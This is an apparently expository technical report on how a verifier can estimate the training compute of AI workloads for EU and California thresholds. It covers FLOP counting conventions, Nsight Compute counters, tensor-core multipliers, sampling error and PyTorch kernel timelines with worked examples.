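# Estimating the compute a GPU workload used from execution traces, counters and power

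## What is counted, and what a verifier can observe

The training compute of an AI model is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Legislators in the European Union and California use this number to decide which developers take on extra safety duties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a cap on training operations as an example of a rule where states might want to check each other's compliance. Chips have no built-in meter for training compute, so developers calculate it from the design of their model, or from how many chips they ran and for how long. Everyone else must trust the result or recalculate it from a physical record. The operator is the party that runs the hardware and declares its use, and the verifier is the party that checks the declaration.

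### Operations, kernels and peak rates

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition together in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add. *Estimation*, the method notes for the research institute Epoch AI's database of AI models, counts this instruction as two FLOP, as chip makers do when they state performance. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that some software tools count it as one. A total given without its counting convention may therefore be off by a factor of two.

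Most developers train AI models on GPUs, chips that run a long sequence of kernels. A kernel is a single program launched on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication or one attention step, in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. Matrix multiplications account for nearly all of the arithmetic. Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix produces M×N entries, each of which needs K multiplications and about K additions, so the textbook count is 2MNK operations. Tensor cores, GPU units that multiply small matrix tiles, do most of this arithmetic.

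How fast a GPU computes depends on the numeric format, which is how it represents each number. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Each halving of the bits typically doubles the rate, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A chip's peak rate in a given format is the number of operations it can complete per clock cycle times the number of cycles per second, so a chip whose clock slows down cannot reach its peak. The 16-bit peak is 989 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for the H100, NVIDIA's widely used data-centre GPU, and 312 TFLOP/s for the older A100. Both figures appear in the code of *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023).

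### One run, two correct totals

A training run has two valid operation counts. Model operations are those the model's mathematics requires, given its architecture and data, and executed operations are those the chips carried out.

Model operations are simple to count for a language model. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. Each of its N parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or part of one), for a total of about 2N operations. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters. It takes about 4N operations per token, because each layer requires one calculation for its own weights and another for the error signal passed to the previous layer. Together, the two passes take about 6N operations per token.

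The number of executed operations can be well above that. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. If storing them all would take more memory than the GPUs have, operators discard some and repeat part of the forward pass later, which is called recomputation. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips execute 8N operations per token, a third more than the 6N model operations. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, model operations total 6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13, or 9.0×10^24. With full recomputation, the chips execute 1.2×10^25. The EU's legal threshold of 10^25 lies between the two.

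Tile padding also raises the executed count. Tensor cores work on tiles of fixed size, so a matrix with 1,000 rows, cut into tiles of 128 rows, needs eight tiles and takes as much computation as a matrix with 1,024 rows.

Engineers mostly report efficiency in terms of model operations. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is model operations per second divided by the chip's peak rate for the numeric format:

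MFU = (tokens per second × model operations per token) ÷ peak rate

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts* uses 6N plus a term for attention that grows with the length of the text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 6N alone, with N as the parameters active for each token, because attention made up only about 2% of its pretraining operations. It also leaves out recomputation, as the definition of MFU requires, so chips running at 40% of their peak rate with full recomputation have an MFU of 30%.

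*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) describes MFU as a software-defined metric that a simulator can produce without any hardware. This is convenient for engineers but awkward for a verifier, because a compute estimate based on MFU may only repeat the software's own calculation. For example, *Planner-R1* (2025), a paper on training small language models to plan, calculates total compute by multiplying the MFU that its training library logged by the peak rate, the number of GPUs and the time. The library had obtained that MFU by dividing its own calculated operation count by the same quantities, so the multiplication only recovers that count. Anything missing from the count is also missing from the total, including the compute that generated the model's practice answers, because the library does not log an MFU for that step.

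Even with a real trace, the calculated MFU can depend on the architecture the operator declares. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark built on execution traces, calculates MFU for GPU runs using operations per token, which it derives from the architecture fields of a "workload card". An operator who misstated the architecture on the card would change the MFU without changing the trace.

### What the legal totals include

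Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore treated as a possible source of systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Under both laws, the developer supplies the figure for a model's training compute.

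The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the EU total. Under their annex, providers should, as a general rule, include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples they discard. Providers may leave out model evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, and "recomputation of activations to save memory". They count every operation equally, whatever its numeric format. For recomputation, the EU total therefore matches a count of model operations, and a hardware count of executed operations would overstate it.

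Another mismatch remains after any correction for recomputation, because whether a forward pass counts can depend on what the operator did with its output. A pass that generated private training data counts, while one that tested the finished model does not, even if both ran the same kernels on the same chips.

Providers may use any method if, in their best judgement, its result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The Commission expects them to document their assumptions.

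These rules still applied in late 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review notes that the provisions on general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

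The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation, and France and Germany had pressed for a higher one by July 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

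Enforcement has so far relied on documents. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety and security, the other covered training data and copyright, and the developers themselves had to supply the answers. Providers also have no harmonised European standard for measuring compute. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) states that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

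### Two estimates that need no trace

Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate training compute from general facts about a run, and the Commission's annex offers providers two very similar methods.

One multiplies architecture by data. For a language model with N parameters and D training tokens,

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters. The shortcut ignores attention but works well in practice. Erben and colleagues compare its result for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8×10^25, with 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation.

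The other starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak rate × utilization

Utilization is below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for each other across the network, and because work cannot always be split evenly among them. In a worked example, Epoch AI estimates the training compute of iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 days of V100 time. The V100, an earlier NVIDIA chip, has a peak of 125 TFLOP/s in FP16. At 30% utilization, the estimate is 8.1×10^21 FLOP. OpenAI had published the chip time, but Epoch AI assumed the FP16 format and the 30% utilization.

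The two groups prefer different methods. Epoch AI counts operations from the architecture whenever it has the details, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple, works the same way for every training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal their architecture or dataset size. Both preferences seem reasonable, since Epoch AI works largely from published papers, whereas a regulator can demand logs.

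The hardware method is better suited to a verifier who does not trust the operator. An inspector could, at least in principle, confirm the number of chips and the length of the run on site, whereas the parameter and token counts are part of the claim under dispute. The verifier would still need to establish the numeric format and the utilization. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses. An error of that size matters little on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude, but it can determine whether a run near a legal threshold is judged to be above or below it.

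### A run on 10,000 H100s

Suppose an operator declares that it trained a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days in a 16-bit format. This is a realistic size; Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. Thirty days are 2.592 million seconds, so at the full peak rate the cluster would perform

10,000 × 2.592×10^6 s × 989×10^12 FLOP/s = 2.56×10^25 FLOP

No run achieves that. The total at various utilizations is:

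| Assumed utilization | Total in FLOP | Where the assumption comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 4.6×10^24 | Average in the *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| 30% | 7.7×10^24 | Low end of Epoch AI's typical range |
| 39% | 1.00×10^25 | Value at which the run reaches the EU line |
| 40% | 1.03×10^25 | A common round assumption |
| 50% | 1.28×10^25 | High end of Epoch AI's typical range |
| 60% | 1.54×10^25 | High end of the range in Erben and colleagues |

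At 40% utilization the total is about 1.0×10^25, just over the EU threshold, and at 38% the run falls below it. The Commission's 30% margin does little to resolve this, because around an estimate made at 40% it covers every true utilization from 28% to 52%, including all of Epoch AI's typical range. A provider could in good faith report a total above or below the threshold.

Beam's developers measured 21% utilization in steady pretraining and 18% on average once they included the warm-up after restarts. An outsider who had assumed a round 40% for that run would have overstated its total compute by a factor of 2.2. The developers used the B300, a newer chip than the H100, so their figures do not predict utilization on an H100 cluster.

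The numeric format matters as much. If the same H100s had computed in FP8, their peak rate would have been twice as high, and 40% utilization would mean 2.05×10^25 FLOP. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues advise using the peak rate of the smallest format, deliberately choosing to overestimate compute rather than underestimate it.

Even at its full FP8 peak, this cluster could perform only about 5.1×10^25 operations in 30 days, roughly half of California's threshold of 10^26. The number of chips, their peak rate and the time available set an upper limit on the operations performed. When that limit is below the threshold, a verifier doesn't need a utilization figure or a trace to show that the cluster stayed under it.

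### Records that can replace the assumption

Where the limit is above the threshold, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips did. Four kinds of record can supply some:

- Profiler counters. A profiler is a diagnostic program that reads hardware counters, registers on the chip that count events such as executed instructions, for each kernel. The operator runs it on its own workload.
- Kernel timelines. These are execution traces that list each kernel with its start and end, sometimes with the shapes of the matrices. The operator's own training software writes them.
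- Coarse telemetry. NVIDIA's monitoring software, DCGM, reads a few counters on every GPU in a data centre without any change to the workload. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines two of its signals, tensor-core activity and clock frequency, into Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), which NVIDIA has also compared with production jobs. NVIDIA designs the counters, and whoever administers the machines controls the readings.
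- External power measurement. A meter outside the chip records how much electricity the hardware draws. The verifier can own and install it. A GPU's own power reading is a different matter, since it reaches the verifier through the operator's software and belongs with telemetry.

The operator therefore has the most control over the most detailed records. Baker and colleagues find the same tension when comparing verification methods. They expect that functions built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but consider them hard to secure, partly because the verifier may not trust the chip's supplier. Off-chip sensors such as power meters could be added to existing hardware, but someone would first have to design or find suitable ones and protect them from tampering.

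Some records are also closer to an operation count than others. An instruction counter comes close to counting executed operations, but the verifier must still subtract recomputation and padding to get model operations. A power meter measures watts, and converting watts to operations requires a model of how much energy each kind of work uses. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best achievable utilization and its power draw among the open research problems.

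None of this covers chips that the verifier does not know about. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking declared uses. That search includes compute accounting, which checks that the declared workloads add up to the total inferred from sensor readings.

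## Counting executed instructions with a profiler

Counting arithmetic instructions is the most direct way to find out how many operations a GPU executed. Engineers do this with Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler for individual kernels, usually to find out why a kernel is slow. For a verifier, the one weak step is converting tensor-core instruction counts into operations, which requires knowing how many operations each instruction performs. Profiling also disturbs a run too much to be used for a whole month of training.

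### From instructions to operations

NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* describes how the operator launches their program through Nsight Compute, which inserts measurement libraries into the program's process. These libraries intercept calls to the GPU driver, detect each kernel launch and collect the counters the operator requested.

Arithmetic outside the tensor cores needs three counters for each numeric format, one each for additions, multiplications and fused multiply-adds. A fused multiply-add is two operations, so

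operations = add + mul + 2 × fma

*Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied this formula to a model that finds extreme weather in climate images, running on V100 GPUs. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads execute the same instruction together. A program can switch off some of the threads in a warp for a given instruction. The three counters exclude those threads, so the sum includes only operations that took place.

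Nsight Compute also has warp-level counters, which rise by one per warp however many threads take part. Confusing them with per-thread counters can cause an error of a factor of 32. *Why my kernel only show in some Roofline graph*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, shows a profile of a kernel with 524,288 FP32 fused multiply-adds at warp level. If every thread was active, the kernel performed 524,288 × 32 × 2, or about 34 million, operations. Counter names are also easy to mix up. The table by Yang and colleagues repeats the FP16 counter names in its FP64 row. *Hierarchical Roofline Analysis* (Yang, 2020), a survey of measurement tools, gives the correct names.

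Tensor cores need a second formula, because one tensor instruction multiplies a pair of small tiles on behalf of a whole warp or more:

tensor operations = tensor instructions × operations per instruction

In AI workloads, this second formula accounts for nearly all of the total, even when tensor instructions are rare. In the forum profile, about 2% of the kernel's 3 million instructions were tensor instructions and 17% were FP32 multiply-adds. At 2,048 operations each, the tensor instructions would still have done about four times as much arithmetic as the FP32 ones.

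### The tensor-core multiplier

The tile size determines the number of operations per instruction. By the textbook formula, a 16×8×8 tile takes 2 × 16 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 operations, and a 16×8×16 tile takes 4,096. The hard part is knowing which tile size the instructions used.

For the V100, Yang and colleagues multiplied by 512, which corresponds to an 8×8×4 tile. In a later forum thread, *Why the Compute Throughput's value is different from the actual Performance*, a user with an A100 asked whether 512 applied only to the V100 and should be 4,096 for a kernel with 16×8×16 tiles. The formula gives 4,096 for that tile size. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025), which studies how quickly and efficiently NVIDIA's small Jetson computers run neural networks, multiplied by 2,048 for Ampere, the chip generation that includes the A100.

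So the multiplier depends on more than the GPU's generation and model. Prashanthi and colleagues took their counts on an RTX 3090, an Ampere workstation card. The user who started another forum thread, *Tensor Core Flops*, ran 16×8×16 instructions on the same card. Both multipliers can be right, because the tile also depends on the numeric format. Prashanthi and colleagues ran their models in FP32 by default, which Ampere chips convert to TF32, a shorter format, wherever they can use tensor cores.

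Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns shows how much depends on the choice. The product takes 2 × 4,096³, or 137.4 billion operations, whichever tile the kernel uses:

| Tile | Operations per instruction | Instructions needed | Result if someone multiplies by 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8×4 | 512 | 268.4 million | 549.8 billion |
| 16×8×8 | 2,048 | 67.1 million | 137.4 billion |
| 16×8×16 | 4,096 | 33.6 million | 68.7 billion |

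A factor-of-two error would lower the estimate for the run on 10,000 H100s from 1.03×10^25 to about 5.1×10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, even if every instruction count were correct.

The counters have also changed. NVIDIA's earlier profiler, nvprof, had a single counter for all FP64 operations, but Yang lists only a utilization metric for tensor cores. Nsight Compute replaced the single counter with the three instruction counters and added one for tensor instructions. NVIDIA now documents two separate pipelines for matrix instructions, "tensor" and "tc". In the forum profile, which comes from a newer chip, Thor, the matrix instructions belong to the "tc" pipeline. A script written for the V100 could miss them and return a tensor-core total close to zero.

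Current versions of Nsight Compute can do the multiplication automatically. A reply in *Tensor Core Flops* lists counters for the RTX 3090's chip that count tensor operations directly, with one for each combination of input and output format. They cover BF16, FP16, TF32, FP64 and three integer formats. Most have separate versions for sparsity on and off, where sparsity is a mode in which the hardware skips certain zeros. One user's copy in that thread, version 2025.2.1, did not show these counters, but version 2025.3.0 did. On Thor, the equivalent counter's name includes the name of the instruction.

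These counters remove the need to guess a tile, and a verifier should prefer them wherever they exist. The verifier still has to add up every format, since the EU total counts all operations equally, and no error message appears if a format is left out. For sparse operations, the verifier would also need to check whether the counter includes multiplications the hardware skipped. Other vendors' chips need a separate method. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, a page on its profiler's metrics, refers to AMD's own counting conventions and notes that some Instinct GPUs have no FLOP counters.

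### Checks against known work

A good way to test an operation counter is to run code whose operation count is known in advance. Czaja, Grygielski and colleagues (2020) did this on an Intel Xeon processor in *Applying the Roofline Model for Deep Learning performance optimizations*. They were unsure whether its counters treated a fused multiply-add as one operation or two, so they wrote the instruction in assembly and watched the counter. It rose by two for each fused multiply-add and by one for each ordinary vector addition. They then wrote a longer assembly program and counted its operations by hand, and the counters gave the same number.

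To isolate a single kernel, Czaja and colleagues ran their test program twice, once with the kernel and once with only the setup, and subtracted the second count from the first. Their method failed for max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, because it consists of comparisons and data movement, and the floating-point counters don't include either. Excluding them is correct under the definition of FLOP, but it means that a processor can be busy while its operation count does not increase.

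Two tools can give different counts for the same program. Yang measured a materials-science program on Intel's Knights Landing processor with LIKWID, which reads hardware counters, and with Intel's SDE, which emulates the processor. LIKWID gave 5,052 billion operations and SDE gave 5,840 billion, about 16% more. Yang considers SDE more accurate for instruction counts. LIKWID counts the smaller steps that the processor splits instructions into, and its counts sometimes don't show how many numbers an instruction handled.

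The evidence for GPUs is less direct. Prashanthi and colleagues calculated the operations of five neural networks from their architecture and compared the results with Nsight Compute's counts on the RTX 3090. They used this workstation card because the Jetson devices do not support all the necessary counters.

| Model | Profiler count (billion) | Calculated count (billion) | Calculated relative to profiler |
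|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 579.89 | 526.63 | −9.2% |
| MobileNetv3 (images) | 46.44 | 29.31 | −36.9% |
| YOLO-v8n (object detection) | 545.09 | 565.75 | +3.8% |
| LSTM (text) | 0.80 | 0.75 | −6.3% |
| BERT Large (text) | 5,835.23 | 5,064.72 | −13.2% |

They treated the profiler count as the reference, so the comparison tests their calculation. It is also a rough check on the profiler count. If 2,048 had been wrong by a factor of two for most tensor instructions, the calculation and the profiler count could hardly have agreed to within 15% for four of the five models. But a 10% error in the profiler count would not stand out.

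Most of the profiler's counts are higher than the calculated ones, as expected, because the profiler counts executed operations and the calculation counts model operations. Prashanthi and colleagues traced MobileNet's large gap to tile padding. When they changed one of its layers to fit the tiles, the gap for that layer fell below 6%. Padding cannot explain the result for YOLO, where the profiler counted fewer operations than the calculation. Either the calculation is too high, or some kernels used an algorithm that needs fewer operations than the textbook one.

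*Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the counting hardware more directly. It examined how CUPTI, the NVIDIA library that lets other software read GPU counters, turns counter values into results. Nsight Compute and CUPTI both rely on NVPerf, a closed-source component that identifies the hardware counters needed for a requested metric. CUPTI then sets up those counters through the driver. After the kernel runs, the counter values go into a buffer in the computer's main memory, and NVPerf combines them into a total, average, minimum or maximum for the chip.

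The buffer still holds a separate value for each streaming multiprocessor (SM), the repeated block of a GPU that contains its tensor cores. Wang and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA encodes these values and built a profiler, UnitSight, to read them. On an H20, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, they recombined the values and got results identical to CUPTI's for all of the roughly 44,000 SM metrics and 29,000 cache metrics they compared.

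But both sides of that comparison used the same buffer. The match shows that Wang and colleagues decoded the buffer correctly, but a faulty hardware counter would have produced the same wrong number twice. Their second check is more informative for a verifier. They wrote test kernels that kept different SMs busy for different lengths of time and recorded their own durations with the chip's clock. UnitSight's figures for active cycles differed from those records by at most 0.2%. In another test, each kernel read from only one section of the shared cache, and the counters assigned at least 99.99% of the reads to that section.

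These tests covered cycles and memory reads, not arithmetic. They make a gross fault in the counting hardware less likely, but a verifier would still want to test the operation counters on the chip in question. The 4,096-wide matrix product would be a suitable test because its dimensions fit all three tiles exactly. With an ordinary matrix-multiplication kernel, the tensor counters should total 137,438,953,472.

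### What profiling does to the workload

A GPU can track only a limited number of hardware events at once. If a user asks for more, Nsight Compute runs the same kernel several times and collects some of the counters on each pass. Before the first pass, it saves all the GPU memory that the kernel can access, and before each later pass, it restores whatever the kernel overwrote. Saving and restoring more memory takes longer.

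This method, called kernel replay, fails for some kernels. NVIDIA warns that a kernel will typically hang if it needs responses from the CPU while it runs, because the responses arrive only on the first pass. Kernels that must run at the same time as others also need a different mode, and these may well include kernels that exchange data between GPUs during training.

Two alternatives avoid these problems at a price:

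- Application replay runs the whole program again for each pass. The program must launch the same kernels each time, which is not a given. Yang and colleagues collected one counter per run and found that TensorFlow, the software running their model, chose algorithms at random from one run to the next. They had to install an extra NVIDIA package to make it deterministic.
- Range replay records a stretch of the program and repeats it as a unit, so kernels can overlap as they normally would. It gives one total for the stretch, which is all a verifier needs. But it does not support several common features, including CUDA graphs, which launch many kernels as a single package.

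The overhead also depends on the type of counter. Hardware counters add very little. The counters for ordinary additions, multiplications and fused multiply-adds add more, because Nsight Compute obtains them by software patching, which modifies the kernel so that each counted instruction runs additional code. The tensor-instruction counter that Yang and colleagues used does not need patching. A verifier who counted only tensor operations, with few enough counters for a single pass, could therefore avoid both patching the kernel and saving and restoring memory, but would miss the small share of arithmetic done outside the tensor cores.

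Nsight Compute normally makes kernels run one after another and holds the GPU's clock at its base frequency so that results are repeatable. These settings slow the workload but do not change how many operations a given kernel executes, so profiled counts are more useful to a verifier than profiled speeds.

### The operator's part in the measurement

The operator has to start the workload through Nsight Compute, and so chooses which kernels to profile. Leaving kernels out is normal, since NVIDIA recommends it to reduce overhead. An inspector would need to see the command that started the profiler as well as its output.

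An operator could also hand over an incomplete count in good faith. When the tool repeats a whole program to measure a range, its per-instruction counts leave out kernels that the software compiled while running.

Deliberate falsification also looks feasible. To learn how NVPerf calculates each metric, Wang and colleagues filled its buffer with test values and looked at the metrics it produced. An operator who controls the machine could presumably do the same to a real measurement, and NVIDIA's software would then calculate a normal-looking result from invented counts. To rule this out, a verifier would need control over the GPU's host computer, or some way to protect the values between the chip and the report.

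### What sampling means for the total

Nsight Compute can also read hardware counters at regular intervals while a kernel runs. The shortest interval is one microsecond on most recent chips and 20,000 clock cycles on the A100, and the user can request only counters that fit into a single pass. If there are no gaps between intervals, the readings add up to the full count. But at one reading per microsecond, each GPU in the 10,000-GPU example would produce 2.6 trillion readings per counter over 30 days. It is more practical to profile a small part of the run and scale up.

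Training lends itself to this because it repeats the same step, one batch of data at a time, very many times:

total ≈ number of steps × average operations per profiled step

Scaling by steps is safer than scaling by time, because the GPU runs more slowly under the profiler's default settings than in production. Multiplying the speed measured under the profiler by the length of the real run would therefore give too low a total.

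The random part of the sampling error is small. Suppose the operations per step vary with a standard deviation of 5%, which is more variation than most pretraining steps show. The average of 100 randomly chosen steps then has a standard error of 5% ÷ √100, or 0.5%. The estimated total would be within about 1% of the true value 95% of the time, well within the 30% margin that the Commission allows.

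Rare, compute-heavy steps cause larger errors. Suppose that 2% of steps take ten times as many operations as the rest. If a verifier profiles 20 random steps, there is a 67% chance that the sample includes none of the heavy ones, which makes the estimate 15% too low. With 100 steps, the chance falls to 13%. The low estimate would also look precise, because the sampled steps would all have similar operation counts. These probabilities no longer apply if the operator picks the steps or knows in advance when the profiler will run.

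The same problem arises when a verifier samples hardware instead of time. Wang and colleagues profiled a text-generation kernel on an H20. The kernel split its work into 128 equal pieces across 78 SMs, so 50 SMs processed two pieces and 28 processed one. Scaling up from one of the busier SMs would overstate the kernel's work by 22%, while using one of the others would understate it by 39%. Nsight Compute avoids this within a chip by adding up the counts from all the SMs. Across a cluster, where GPUs may hold different parts of a model, the verifier has to choose a representative set of GPUs.

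Sampling also cannot show how many steps the workload ran. The verifier takes that number from the operator's logs, and any error in it causes a proportional error in the estimate. If the logs omit a tenth of the steps, the estimate is a tenth too low, however many steps the verifier profiled. Steps that the cluster repeated after a crash are easy to miss because the model's final step number does not include them.

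## Reconstructing operation counts from kernel timelines and tensor shapes

Training software can record which kernels ran and when, which disrupts training far less than counting their instructions with a profiler. On a GPU, this record contains no operation counts, so an analyst has to calculate them from the matrix sizes. The calculation is reliable for ordinary matrix multiplications whose sizes are in the record, but it depends on a record written by the operator's software.

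### What a timeline holds

PyTorch, a library for building and training AI models, includes a profiler that writes a kernel timeline to a file. Each entry gives a kernel's name, start time, duration and launch size (the number of thread blocks the GPU runs for that kernel and the number of threads in each). The file can also show which PyTorch call launched the kernel, such as `aten::mm`, which multiplies two matrices.

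A kernel's name rarely gives the size of the job. AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* follows a convolution from one line of Python, through PyTorch's tensor library and a wrapper for the chip maker's own library, to a kernel named `igemm_fwd_gtcx2_nhwc`, which doesn't include the dimensions of the data. Those come from the tensor shapes (the dimensions of the arrays passed to each call), which PyTorch records only if the user turns on the `record_shapes` option.

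Recording a timeline adds little overhead. *CCL-Bench 1.0* reports 0.22%, averaged over six training steps of a 1.88-billion-parameter model on two NVIDIA L40 GPUs. The measurements varied by 2.67%, so the overhead was too small to distinguish from noise. However, the files are large. Traces of runs on more than 500 chips approach 100 GB, even though the benchmark asks for as few as five training steps. At that rate, a similar trace of the 10,000-GPU run would be about 2 TB. A verifier would therefore get only a sample of steps, which has the same sampling problems as profiling.

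### A feed-forward block, forward and backward

Rebuilding an operation count means matching each kernel to the call that launched it, applying the formula for that call to the recorded tensor shapes, and adding up the results.

A feed-forward block, a standard part of a language model, multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W1, applies a simple function to every entry to get H, and multiplies H by another weight matrix W2 to get the output Y. For example, a block might process 8,192 tokens, represent each by 4,096 numbers, and have an inner layer 16,384 numbers wide.

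In the backward pass, the two calculations for each layer are also matrix products. One combines the error signal with the weights, and the other combines it with the layer's input. The formulas are from a reply in *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum. In the table, dY is the error signal for Y, dH′ is the error signal at the output of the first product, and ᵀ marks a matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

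| Pass | Product | Shapes in the timeline | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | X · W1 | 8,192×4,096 and 4,096×16,384 | 1.10×10^12 |
| Forward | H · W2 | 8,192×16,384 and 16,384×4,096 | 1.10×10^12 |
| Backward | dY · W2ᵀ | 8,192×4,096 and 4,096×16,384 | 1.10×10^12 |
| Backward | Hᵀ · dY | 16,384×8,192 and 8,192×4,096 | 1.10×10^12 |
| Backward | dH′ · W1ᵀ | 8,192×16,384 and 16,384×4,096 | 1.10×10^12 |
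| Backward | Xᵀ · dH′ | 4,096×8,192 and 8,192×16,384 | 1.10×10^12 |

All six products involve the same three dimensions in different orders, so each takes 2 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 16,384 operations, for a total of 6.60×10^12. The 6N shortcut gives the same result, since the block has 134.2 million weights and 6 × 134.2 million × 8,192 tokens is also 6.60×10^12. The function between the layers adds only 0.05% to the forward pass, even at eight operations per entry.

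The timeline also shows where the operations differ from what the shortcut assumes. The first layer of a model has no earlier layer to pass an error signal to, so one of its backward products never runs. If the operator recomputes the forward pass, X · W1 and H · W2 appear again during the backward pass, and the total rises to 8.80×10^12. A count from shapes therefore includes recomputation, but it excludes tile padding because the formula uses the true dimensions.

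A kernel timeline is useful under the EU rules, which let providers leave out recomputation, because it lists each repeated matrix product separately. A profiler's total combines recomputation with everything else. AMD's *The Trace2Tree data model* describes a data structure that links kernels to the calls that launched them and separates forward from backward calls. A verifier could use such links to find forward products that ran a second time and subtract their operations from the count.

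### How PyTorch counts

In an early experiment for Epoch AI, Hobbhahn ran 13 image-classification networks on an NVIDIA P100 GPU to compare several counting tools. Three older packages and PyTorch's own profiler agreed closely on the forward pass after Hobbhahn adjusted for their different ways of counting a fused multiply-add, but none of them covered the backward pass.

The only method that did was a combination of PyTorch's profiler and Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's timeline recorder. It gave some calls a count of zero and counted a single call in one network 16 times. A batch of 64 images should take 64 times as many operations as one image, but for some networks the counts did not scale that way. Deleting the duplicates left the false zeros in place, but Hobbhahn then found that the backward pass took about twice as many operations as the forward pass, as theory predicts.

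*The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter* explains that the backward pass was hard to count because earlier packages worked from a description of the model, such as its list of layers, which doesn't include that pass. The thread presents a counter that intercepts every call PyTorch makes, so it counts backward passes and recomputation without special treatment. One user pointed out that the counter's first version treated each multiply-add as one operation, so its totals were half what they should have been.

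PyTorch now includes a counter of this kind, FlopCounterMode. It does not read a saved timeline. It applies the formulas while the program runs, using 2MNK for a matrix multiplication. PyTorch's *torch.utils* (2023), the documentation for this part of the library, describes the result as theoretical and "not a hardware performance measurement". Some of its rules matter for a declared total:

- If a call has no formula, PyTorch tries to break it into calls that do. If that fails, the call adds zero.
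- The counter includes only work that runs while it is switched on.
- It ignores any savings from skipping zeros or masked entries. Its built-in attention formulas therefore give an upper limit for language models in which each token attends only to earlier ones.
- Custom kernels need a formula from whoever wrote them, or they may add nothing.

A total can therefore be too low without any sign of an error. The development version described in PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* partly fixes this with an option that lists certain calls the counter could not handle. The option also affects kernels written in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. When the option is off, as it is by default, the counter counts a Triton kernel without running it, so the total includes work that the GPU did not do.

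PyTorch's profiler has a separate setting, `with_flops`, that adds estimated operation counts to the timeline. According to its documentation, it covers matrix multiplication and two-dimensional convolution. In *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*, a user reports that many calls still got a count of zero, while simple additions and multiplications got a count even though the documentation does not mention them. This is only one user's experience, but a verifier should test the setting on a known workload before using its numbers.

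### Reading a saved trace with TraceLens

TraceLens, an analysis tool from AMD, calculates operation counts by applying formulas to tensor shapes, and takes the measured time from the trace (AMD, *Model op performance without a trace*, 2026). It has formulas for more than a dozen classes of call, including matrix multiplication, attention and convolution. Because it works from saved files and doesn't need a GPU, a verifier can repeat the calculation without relying on the operator's arithmetic. AMD's *What is TraceLens?* describes the tool's PyTorch report as well tested on traces from both AMD and NVIDIA hardware.

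Operations are harder to count in fused kernels, which do the work of several calls at once. These kernels are common because PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, creates them automatically. Chu and Li (2026), in *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch*, explain that the compiler uses the chip maker's library for matrix multiplications where it can, and combines steps that need less compute, such as additions and normalisation, into fused Triton kernels.

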